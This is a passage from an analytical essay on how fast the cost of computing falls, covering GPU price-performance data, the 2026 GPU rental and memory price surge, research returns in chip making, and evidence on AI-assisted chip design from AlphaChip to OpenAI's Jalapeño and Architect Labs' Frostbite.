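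A forecaster who expects production to keep growing at its recent pace doesn't need to know why costs are falling. Suppose cumulative output has doubled every year, and the cost of a robot has fallen 20% a year to $50,000. If both trends continue for ten more years, the robot will cost about $5,400, whatever is causing the decline.

The cause matters if the company wants to fit the same ten doublings into five years. If experience caused the whole fall, the robot will cost $5,400 after five years. If experience and outside progress contribute equally, as they did on average in the war, it will cost $9,400. If production makes no difference, it will cost $16,400. When the only evidence is a few years of steady growth, the equal split is a more sensible starting point than either extreme, but wartime products varied too much for anyone to rely on it.

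More years of steady growth would reduce the random error but would reveal little about the cause. A robot maker that lost a big order, or suddenly won one for reasons unrelated to its costs, would provide better evidence. If its costs kept falling at the same yearly rate while its output collapsed, experience would probably not be the main reason.

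## What computing has cost, and what each improvement took

Robot makers have only a few years of cost data, but cost records for computing go back to when people did sums by hand. Economists have also estimated how much research it took to improve chips, and the case for a fast design loop depends heavily on that estimate.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus compared hand calculation with mechanical calculators and electronic computers. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. Epoch AI's list of past estimates includes a 2001 study by Nordhaus, in which the instructions per second that a dollar buys doubled every 1.6 years. At that pace, a trillionfold improvement takes 40 doublings, or 64 years, so most of the gain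 must have come after the break.

Even for such a long trend, the rate depends on how we measure performance. The same list includes a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom in which instructions per second per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, but FLOP/s per dollar only every 2.3 years. Over 30 years at those rates, the first measure would improve about 205,000-fold and the second about 8,400-fold.

### What a dollar buys in AI chips

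For AI chips, the cost of computing depends most on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using 16 bits instead of 32 makes the numbers less precise but roughly doubles the speed, and AI programs tolerate the loss of precision well.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. The table compares its results with an older Epoch AI series, which covers 470 GPUs of all kinds released between 2006 and 2021.

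| What a dollar buys | Source | Growth per year | Time to double | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit computing, all GPUs | Epoch AI | 33% | 2.5 years | 17 times |
| 32-bit computing, GPUs common in AI research | Epoch AI | 40% | 2.1 years | 28 times |
| 32-bit computing | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 31% | 2.5 years | 15 times |
| 16-bit computing | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% | 2.0 years | 31 times |
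| 16-bit computing, skipping zeros | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 50% | 1.7 years | 57 times |
| Memory capacity | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 9% | 8.0 years | 2.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 8% | 9.2 years | 2.1 times |

The two general estimates for 32-bit computing agree closely, although they cover very different sets of chips. The 16-bit estimate is higher partly because of changes that Nvidia can't repeat. Its data-centre chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the chips' 32-bit speed for those years. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. The two changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. If they raised speed per dollar by as much, they would account for more than a third of the roughly nine doublings since 2007, and the remaining doublings would have taken over three years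 each.

Skipping zeros gives a further gain, but only when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate, for 2023 to 2025, is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 21 months. This is faster than every long-run rate except the one that skips zeros, but it covers only two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still puts the long-run doubling time at about 2.5 years, with the newest chips on the same trend.

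Memory has improved much more slowly. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data is limited by bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the processor, and gains little from a faster processor. Performance per dollar for such programs has taken about nine years to double, instead of two. Shorter number formats help here too, because each number takes up less memory. These memory rates are based on the price of the whole GPU, so they don't measure the price of memory chips, which fell quickly for decades.

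All of these estimates depend on uncertain prices. Nvidia usually doesn't publish a retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips they studied out of their per-dollar calculations. The prices also include Nvidia's profit, so we can't use them to work out how the cost of making a chip has changed.

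### Six times the price

Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). Yet the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, according to Epoch AI. Since it costs about six times as much, it must be about 100 times as fast.

Epoch AI doesn't give the number format behind this comparison, but we can work out what it probably is. The P100 performs about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Nvidia's specifications list about 990 trillion for the H100. The H100 is therefore 52 times as fast and provides about nine times as much computation per dollar. Switching to 8-bit numbers, which the P100 couldn't take advantage of, would roughly double this to about 17 times. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every 18 months for buyers who could use 8-bit numbers, but took nearly two years to double for those who needed 16-bit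 numbers.

Inflation makes less difference over such a short period. US consumer prices rose about 22% between 2016 and 2022, so in constant dollars the H100 cost about five times as much as the P100, and computation per dollar rose about 21-fold instead of 17-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation either. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would raise their figure for annual growth in 16-bit computing per dollar from 41% to about 44%.

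A more extreme claim is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, who in 2024 presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years. He compared the P100 chip using 16-bit numbers with the B200 using 4-bit numbers, and the B200 figure included the speedup from skipping zeros. The shorter format accounts for a factor of about four and skipping zeros for a factor of two, which leaves a gain of about 130 times per chip. Prices of Nvidia's top chips also rose about 23% a year, or fivefold over eight years. The gain per dollar in a fixed number format was therefore closer to 26 times, or a doubling about every 20 months.

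### When rents went up

Many AI companies rent chips instead of buying them, and the hourly rent depends on more than the purchase price. A purchase price of $34,000 comes to 97 cents an hour over four years of continuous use, or 65 cents over six. The owner must also pay for the rest of the server, the network, the building and electricity, and allow for hours when nobody rents the chip.

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Until late 2025, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells rental price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in the market. Its index comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers,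 which it checks against transactions.

The rise in H100 rental prices cut the computing that each rental dollar buys by 28%. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, making up for this would take about 14 months.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand, as companies ran many more AI agents and generated more images and video. Supply also tightened. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. AI companies also renewed their contracts for older chips instead of releasing the chips to other customers. Some renewed H100 contracts at the same hourly price as two or three years earlier.

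It is less clear where rents stood at the end of 2026. Phillips (2026) reported on November 30, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that GPU rents and the prices of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, had moved in opposite directions during the year. Investors treat both as signs of demand for AI, but token prices are a poor guide to the cost of hardware because better software can also make tokens cheaper by producing them with less computing.

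Two articles in The Information also suggest a surplus. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports brokers' impression that some AI companies had committed to more servers than they could use. Rents can change direction within weeks, much faster than chip designs, which take years to change.

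### Memory becomes the largest bill

Memory prices rose far more than rents. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory for new servers, were heading for about five times their level a year earlier. Contract prices for DRAM, the broader category that includes DDR5, then rose about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and an estimated 20% or so in the fourth, according to *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

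The market researcher TrendForce gave a lower estimate for the fourth quarter. It forecast that prices would rise 10 to 15% for DRAM and 15 to 20% for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce repeated the DRAM forecast on November 18. With either estimate, DRAM would end the year at about three times its first-quarter price.

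TrendForce expected memory prices to keep rising throughout 2027, with increases slowing to between zero and 5% a quarter in the second half. These increases would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Prices were still rising in November, though more slowly, and the slowdown didn't mean the shortage was ending. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% over the next two or three quarters.

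This affects AI chips directly because high-bandwidth memory is their most expensive component. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their AI chips.

| Component | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies (the processors themselves) | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

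If every component's cost were at an unfavourable extreme, memory's share could have been anywhere from 42 to 62% in early 2024 and from 54 to 73% in late 2025. Part of the increase in share comes from putting more memory on each chip. Nvidia's H100 launched with 80 gigabytes, and its B300 of 2025 has 270. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

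Logic dies account for a small share of the cost of an AI chip's components, so AI could save only a little by making them smaller. If better design halved the processor's silicon area, and so halved its cost, the components would cost only 6 or 7% less. Design can save much more by getting more computing out of the same parts, but then the memory has to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

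TrendForce put the 2027 price of HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, 270 gigabytes would cost $6,500 to $11,900, more than a whole P100 cost in 2016.

Large cloud companies already spend much of their capital budgets on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that their capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If so, their spending on memory would more than double in 2027, and their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 10%.

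### Telling a shortage from a halt

The price of computing can stop falling because of a shortage or because technical progress has halted. A shortage raises the price of a product without making it any harder to produce. If progress halts, new products stop being better or cheaper to make than old ones. We need evidence other than price to tell which has happened.

An H100 performed the same in March 2026 as in October 2025, so the 38% rise in its rent must have come from the market. Newer chips have become more efficient. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. Efficiency is a better test of progress than price because buyers can't change it by bidding against each other.

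The AI computing capacity that chip makers added each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, but prices rose because demand grew even faster. Under Wright's law, this much extra production should have reduced the cost of making each chip while its price was rising, which would widen suppliers' profit margins. If progress halted, costs would stop falling, but competition would still push prices down towards those costs.

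A clearer test will be possible when memory is plentiful again. An H100's worth of computing rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, the same computing should cost about 98 cents an hour on the best available chips by October 2027. If memory supply has recovered by then and the price is still $1.70, progress in making computing cheaper has probably stalled. If the price is $2.35 and memory makers are still turning customers away, we won't be able to tell from it whether progress has stalled.

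Memory is the hardest to judge. Its price rose fivefold within a year because of a shortage, since technology doesn't get worse that quickly. But the amount of memory per dollar of GPU was growing by only 9% a year before most of the rise, so memory may not improve as quickly as processors when the shortage ends. To find out, we would need to know how many bits manufacturers can fit on each square millimetre of silicon and how much each square millimetre costs to process.

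### Eighteen times the research

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by chip companies and the makers of their equipment, then divided the total by the wages of skilled workers. The result, a rough measure of how many researchers the money could have hired, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

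Transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year (in natural logarithms) while research effort rose 18-fold, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18. This decline is the basis for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

Davidson and colleagues use the same record as evidence for high returns to research. Over those 43 years, transistors per chip doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled only 4.2 times, or about five doublings of performance for each doubling of research.

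The two conclusions are compatible. Bloom and colleagues use a formula of this form:

growth rate of A = h × S / A^β

Here A is the performance of the technology, S is the research effort in a year, and h is a constant. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder. If β were zero, a research team of fixed size could keep improving the technology by the same percentage every year.

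A's growth rate stayed constant while S grew 6.7% a year, so A^β must also have grown 6.7% a year. A grew 35% a year, so β is 0.067 divided by 0.35, or about 0.2. Adding up the research over time gives the formula used earlier for a design loop, A = k × Rʳ, where r, the returns to research, equals 1/β, or about 5. Both values mean that each doubling of performance takes about 15% more research than the one before.

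Ideas for improving chips have been getting harder to find, but more slowly than ideas elsewhere. In the whole economy, each doubling of productivity has required cumulative research to grow about eightfold. Chip research had to grow 18-fold because the industry achieved so many doublings, not because each was much harder than the last.

### How firm is the estimate of five?

Davidson and colleagues apply the estimate to FLOP/s per dollar, but Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip. We can see how much the choice of measure matters by dividing research effort's doubling time, about 10.3 years, by the doubling times of other measures.

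| Measure | Time to double | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second per dollar (Nordhaus, 2001) | 1.6 years | 6.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 2.0 years | 5.2 |
| 16-bit computing per dollar, Nvidia | 2.0 years | 5.1 |
| 32-bit computing per dollar, Nvidia | 2.5 years | 4.0 |
| Memory capacity per dollar of GPU | 8.0 years | 1.3 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar of GPU | 9.2 years | 1.1 |

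These estimates are rough because they apply the growth of research from 1971 to 2014 to data from other periods. If research on GPUs grew 10% a year, the figure for 32-bit computing would fall from 4.0 to 2.9. The two memory figures are even lower because they depend on the price of the whole GPU, including Nvidia's profit. Still, the first four rows suggest that five is a reasonable estimate for processors. For a program limited by memory bandwidth, the returns look close to 1, the level below which a design loop slows down.

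The calculation also uses yearly research as a stand-in for cumulative research. That works if research had been growing at the same steady rate for a long time before 1971, so that all earlier research equaled about 15 years at the 1971 level. But the chip industry was young, and if its earlier research came to only five years at that level, cumulative research grew about 52-fold by 2014 instead of 18-fold, and the estimate of returns falls from about 5 to 3.8.

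A larger problem is that while research grew, chip makers were also gaining experience, building bigger factories and buying better materials from other industries. The estimate attributes all the resulting gains to research, just as a simple experience curve attributes the results of research to production. If research caused only half of the doublings, its returns were about 2.5. The wartime evidence on production can't determine research's share, because it has little bearing on chips and doesn't measure research separately.

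### Thought, experiments and limits

Davidson and colleagues cut the returns from 5 to 3 because the spending that Bloom and colleagues measured paid for experiments as well as thought. They assume that thought makes up 60% of research, which implies that a thousandfold increase in thought, with no extra experiments, has the same effect as a 63-fold increase in research. This may be right if researchers can replace many experiments with simulations, or choose much better experiments.

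But if researchers have to wait for the results of each experiment before planning the next, and experiments take 40% of the time, even unlimited thought makes a project only 2.5 times as fast. So the same 60% share for thought can imply that AI speeds up research 63 times or 2.5 times, depending on whether thought can replace experiments. We can't tell from historical spending which is closer, because the industry has never increased either one a thousandfold while holding the other constant.

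The 60% adjustment also matters more for memory than for processors. It lowers the implied returns for memory bandwidth from 1.1 to 0.7, which is below 1, while those for 32-bit computing fall from 4.0 to 2.4 and stay well above 1. AI might make up for this by choosing experiments better than people do. If it doesn't, a loop that depended on bandwidth would slow down, even though one that depended only on processor speed would accelerate.

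High past returns also don't guarantee high returns near a physical limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that GPU chips are often close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, so Nvidia built its Blackwell processors from two pieces of silicon. The power rating of its top chips rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Nvidia also made room for AI arithmetic by cutting back the circuits for 64-bit numbers, which many scientific programs need, but it can reclaim that space only once.

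Shortening the number format is the clearest example of a gain that is running out. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, each of which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Over a decade when research effort about doubled, 32-bit computing per dollar doubled about four times. A buyer who also moved to 4-bit numbers during that decade would have got about seven doublings. That buyer's next decade is likely to bring closer to four, even if chip research stays just as productive.

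## How much automated design has done for chips

Chip companies research how to manufacture chips and how to design them. Software has been taking over design since the 1970s, so chips have the longest history of any design loop. Nobody could design a modern chip without this software. It is much harder to say how much the software has lowered the price of computing, or how much AI has added to what older software could do.

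### How software took over the work

Designers go through six main steps, although they often return to an earlier one.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A plan of the chip's main parts and the instructions it can carry out |
| Circuit description | Code that specifies what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock |
| Synthesis | A network of logic gates that does what the code specifies |
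| Placement | A position for every block and gate |
| Routing | Paths for the wires between them |
| Verification | Evidence that the design works, which engineers gather at every step |

In 1971, Intel's engineers laid out the 2,300 transistors of the company's first microprocessor by hand. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. Someone who drew one transistor a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 11,000 years to draw them all.

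Engineers automated chip design one step at a time. In the 1970s they used programs to simulate circuits and route some of the wires. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, set out simple layout rules so that people could design a chip without knowing every detail of the factory. Verilog, a language for describing circuits in code, appeared in 1984. Synopsys, founded in 1986, sold software that converted such code into logic gates, so a designer could write one line of code to add two numbers and let the software choose the gates. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made layouts that the software can repeat millions of times on one chip.

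All this software runs on computers, so each generation of chips helps engineers design the next. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Nvidia made two verification programs run 1.5 times as fast by optimising its Vera processors for design work, and that Nvidia hopes this will speed up the design of Vera's successor. Verification commonly takes 60% of the time spent on a chip project, according to *AI Agents for Design and Verification*, slides from the start-up ChipAgents. If engineers spent all of that time waiting for the two programs, the faster processors would shorten a project by 20%. The real saving must be smaller, because engineers also spend time writing tests and fixing bugs.

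Design software hasn't kept up with the growing complexity of chips. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* puts growth in chip complexity at roughly 50% a year and growth in design productivity at about 20%. At those rates, the effort needed to design each chip would grow by 25% a year and double about every three years. This can't have been going on for long, because effort would have grown about 15,000-fold over 43 years, while Bloom and colleagues found that research on chips rose only 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. One reason effort has grown more slowly is that designers reuse the same blocks within a chip. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore doesn't need twice as much design work. The H100, for example, contains more than a hundred copies of the same processing block.

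### AlphaChip's board game

The best-known attempt to improve on this software with AI is Google's AlphaChip, which positions macros, the large blocks such as memory arrays that have to be placed before software can position millions of gates. If two macros that exchange a lot of data are far apart, their signals take longer and use more power, but if they are too close together, there may be no room for the wires. The number of ways to arrange a thousand blocks in a thousand positions has more than 2,500 digits, so no computer can try them all.

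Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described their solution in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature in 2021. They treated placement as a game, in which the silicon is the board and the macros are the pieces, as *Computers Making Computers* explains. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many moves and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to a high score. A round goes like this:

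1. Software divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the small gates into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. A conventional program positions the clusters, pulling connected parts together and pushing overlapping ones apart.
4. Software estimates the length of the wires and how crowded the gates and wires are, and combines the three numbers into one cost.
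5. The network's reward is the negative of that cost, so training favours layouts with short wires and enough space.

The network gets its reward only after it places the last macro. A bad score does little to show which move was the mistake, so the network needs a great many attempts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of AlphaChip and points out that a good layout depends on things like power delivery, which wire length doesn't measure.

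Google used pre-training to reduce the large number of attempts the network needed. It first trains the network on other blocks, then on the block it wants to lay out. Older methods start from nothing each time, so pre-training could give AlphaChip an advantage that grows with every chip Google designs.

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce chip layouts that matched or beat human ones in power, performance and area. Engineers usually took weeks to do the same work. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPU, a processor for AI. The company claims to have saved thousands of hours of human effort on each generation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

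### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip beat older software, starting with some inside Google. A 2022 study there found that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, did better when properly set up. The method makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

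Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the unpublished parts of Google's method and tested it on public chip designs. They too found that simulated annealing and human experts generally did better. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, compared the two studies and concluded that Google's method did worse than people, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also accused Google of withholding most of the inputs that others would need to check the Nature paper's results.

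Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the method as the Nature paper described it. Their most serious objection was that the critics had skipped pre-training, so the network started untrained. Cheng's group addressed the objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which covers events up to November 2025.

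| Objection | What the group did in the new tests |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from the trained network that Google released in August 2024, and also pre-trained its own |
| Too little computing power | Ran 256 data-collection jobs instead of 26 (Google had run 512) |
| Training stopped too early | Trained for 400 rounds, twice as many as Google suggested |
| Outdated test designs | Added Google's own public test design for a 7-nanometre process, and moved the other designs to a similar process |

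Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than AlphaChip, and simulated annealing used far less computing power. The group had also improved its version of simulated annealing, which reached penalty scores up to 26% lower than before in the same time. AlphaChip became less stable when the group enlarged Google's test design. The group judged the finished layouts by their power, speed and area after routing, as well as by the rough penalty score that AlphaChip trains on.

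These tests address most of the objections, but they can't show how well AlphaChip works inside Google. A network trained on several generations of TPU might do much better on the next TPU than on a university's test chip. The group also left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because it wanted to test the claims made in 2021. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that outsiders had been unable to verify Google's claims but couldn't call them wrong either.

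Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman". AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of Trillium, the TPU Google announced in 2024, with wires on average 6.2% shorter than in the layouts by Google's engineers. Shorter wires make a chip somewhat faster or more efficient, but Google hasn't published how much faster or cheaper Trillium became as a result.

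Simulated annealing's success weakens the claim that learning methods have already added a lot to the design loop, but not the case for the loop itself, since annealing is also automated design. Placement is a small part of chip design. Verification takes up to 70% of the effort in some projects, according to SemiAnalysis, and even instant placement wouldn't shorten it. This is presumably why Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, wants to automate the whole process.

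### Shorter design times

The evidence that AI saves time is better for other steps. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redesign 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told Communications of the ACM that this used to take eight to ten people weeks or months. A program on a single GPU now does it overnight.

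Automating this work saves Nvidia little money. If the work took ten people three months, at $20,000 per person per month (illustrative numbers), it cost $600,000. By comparison, Nvidia spent $10 billion on research and development for its Blackwell GPUs, according to ChipAgents' slides. The main benefit is that Nvidia's other designers can start using the new process months earlier.

Dally said Nvidia also uses AI to lay out blocks, design arithmetic circuits, help verify finished designs, and answer engineers' questions with language models trained on its internal documents.

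The most impressive claim about a whole chip comes from OpenAI. It worked with Broadcom, which helps other companies develop custom chips, to design a processor called Jalapeño for running trained AI models. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and credits AI with making this possible. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this is half the usual time.

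The development time depends on the starting point used. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the team's first hires to tape-out, and say that design work began in mid-2024. They still consider this extremely fast and think it confirms that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also mention OpenAI's heavy spending, practical design choices and very strong team.

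OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip, and Broadcom supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* reports that the two companies credited the fast development to close cooperation between their engineers, Broadcom's experience with custom chips, and OpenAI's models. Nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without AI.

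Deployment comes months after tape-out. Jalapeño's tape-out, 16 months after mid-2024, fell in roughly October 2025, and OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. With nine months of design, the total is 23 months, compared with 32 if design had taken the usual 18. Halving the design time brought deployment forward by nine months but shortened the whole process by only 28%.

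### Better circuits

AI can also improve a chip by finding a better circuit than engineers or older software did. Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced one such system, AlphaEvolve, in a 2025 paper of the same name. It uses language models to generate changes to code and automatic tests to select which ones to keep. Google applied it to an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already optimised the circuit, but AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits to remove, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

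However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary synthesis software independently found the same saving later in the process. The finished chip would have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. This shows why any claim about AI in chip design needs a comparison with the software engineers already have.

AlphaEvolve also improved the programs that run on existing chips. It made one important routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AI also wrote code for Jalapeño that ran selected parts of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Such gains lower the cost of using a chip without changing its design, and companies can apply them to chips they already own.

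In November 2026, OpenAI reported larger improvements to circuits. It had started using its models on Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits in early 2025. The following figures come from 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese account of the results.

| What AI redesigned | Reported result |
|---|---|
| One multiplier | 15% less area, and one clock tick instead of two |
| One adder | 15% less area at the same speed |
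| Jalapeño's vector unit | 13% less area |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | 10% less area |
| Important blocks of AMD's top GPU | Up to 14% better on measures of power, performance and area |
| Important blocks of AMD's next top CPU | Less than 10% better on the same measures |

The areas cover only the standard cells, and the whole chip also contains memory and connections to other chips. OpenAI estimated the savings for the two units itself, and its engineers confirmed the changes when they tested the first chips. The AMD result is stronger evidence that AI can add to what existing tools do, because AMD's engineers had already optimised those blocks thoroughly. AMD has used some of the changes in chips that it recently sent for manufacture.

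OpenAI compares the work on AMD's GPU, which took less than five months, to about a year of normal progress. That would make design at least 2.4 times as fast, but only for the blocks involved. The "up to 14%" figure is the best result, not the average, and improving one block by 14% may make the whole GPU only slightly better.

Circuit design suits AI because software can check each attempt. OpenAI's models rewrite the code, and Synopsys's programs then test whether the circuit still works and measure its power, speed and area. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that, across the field, AI does best on well-defined problems with a reliable way to score the answers, and that people still provide a lot of guidance.

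Since 2020, Synopsys has sold AI that searches for good settings for its chip design software. In 2023, it announced that customers had used the AI on 100 chips that reached tape-out, but that number doesn't measure how much the AI improved the chips. Synopsys and OpenAI are now training a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate design software the way an engineer does.

### How good is Jalapeño?

Another way to judge the design is to test the finished chip. OpenAI ran three publicly available AI models on Jalapeño and on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, and found that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at full load. These figures use each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the Nvidia chips, so multiplying them by those ratings gives the work done by each chip.

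| AI model | Work per watt, relative to Nvidia | Work per chip, relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 times | 1.11 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 0.83 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 times | 0.77 times |

At full load, one Jalapeño does about as much work as one Blackwell chip, or somewhat less. It can make computing cheaper if it costs less to buy or run. Using 700 watts less for five years saves a modest $3,100 or so in electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. OpenAI could save much more by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, but that would lower the price it pays for computing, not the cost of making a chip. Jalapeño is clearly better when users want fast answers, since its responses took between a quarter and three-fifths as long as Blackwell's.

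Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair. Jalapeño uses the newer HBM4 memory, as does Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Rubin systems were already starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only test versions of Jalapeño. Some of Jalapeño's lead therefore comes from better memory, some from designing the chip for a narrower job, and some from its circuits. OpenAI hasn't published a version of the chip without AI's changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

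### What AI can design alone

OpenAI's engineers chose Jalapeño's architecture and used AI to improve parts of it. The start-up Architect Labs gave AI much more freedom. Its *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a processor for which AI agents produced everything from the instruction set to the final layout. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that people mainly decided what the processor should be good at, by choosing 25 test programs.

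While running a program, an ordinary processor has to work out which instructions depend on each other. Frostbite instead runs programs as interaction nets, graphs in which each step changes only a small part and every value has one owner. Steps that change separate parts of the graph can run at the same time, and data can stay in small memories close to where the processor needs it. This could save much of the area and power that other processors use for large shared memories.

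Architect Labs found that Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing processor, averaged over the 25 programs. The agents could tune the design on only ten of them. The average was 3.83 times on the other 15, according to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. It must therefore have been about six times on the ten used for tuning. Testing only those ten would have overstated Frostbite's general advantage by about half.

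The lead on unfamiliar programs is still large, but Architect Labs measured it before manufacturing a chip, and a finished chip can be slower or use more power than simulations predict. The rival was an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions in sequence. Such cores use little power, so they are a reasonable comparison for efficiency, but the fastest server processors are more complex. Three of the test programs were 64 times smaller than in the benchmark they came from, which could favour a design that relies on small memories. Customers would also have to recompile or rewrite their software for an unfamiliar instruction set.

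Frostbite is evidence that AI can explore unusual architectures that engineers have had little time to try, but not that it can design any chip a customer asks for. In October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents released a benchmark for AI chip design, and the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

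Twenty-one months earlier, ChipAgents (2025) had announced that it solved 152 of 156 problems (97.4%) on an older Nvidia benchmark, which required correct Verilog code that matched a specification. The newer score is lower because ChipAgents made the new test more difficult, not because AI has become worse at chip design. ChipAgents sells design agents, so it benefits both from a high score on an old test and from a new test that leaves its product plenty of room to improve.

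The choice of task also affects the results of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI asked five models to improve two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and to design replacements from a written specification. The models scored higher when designing from the specification, but OpenAI points out that this task was easier because a new design could leave out features such as performance counters. Newer models are still getting better quickly at improving existing processors. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on improving PicoRV32.

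### What a better design is worth

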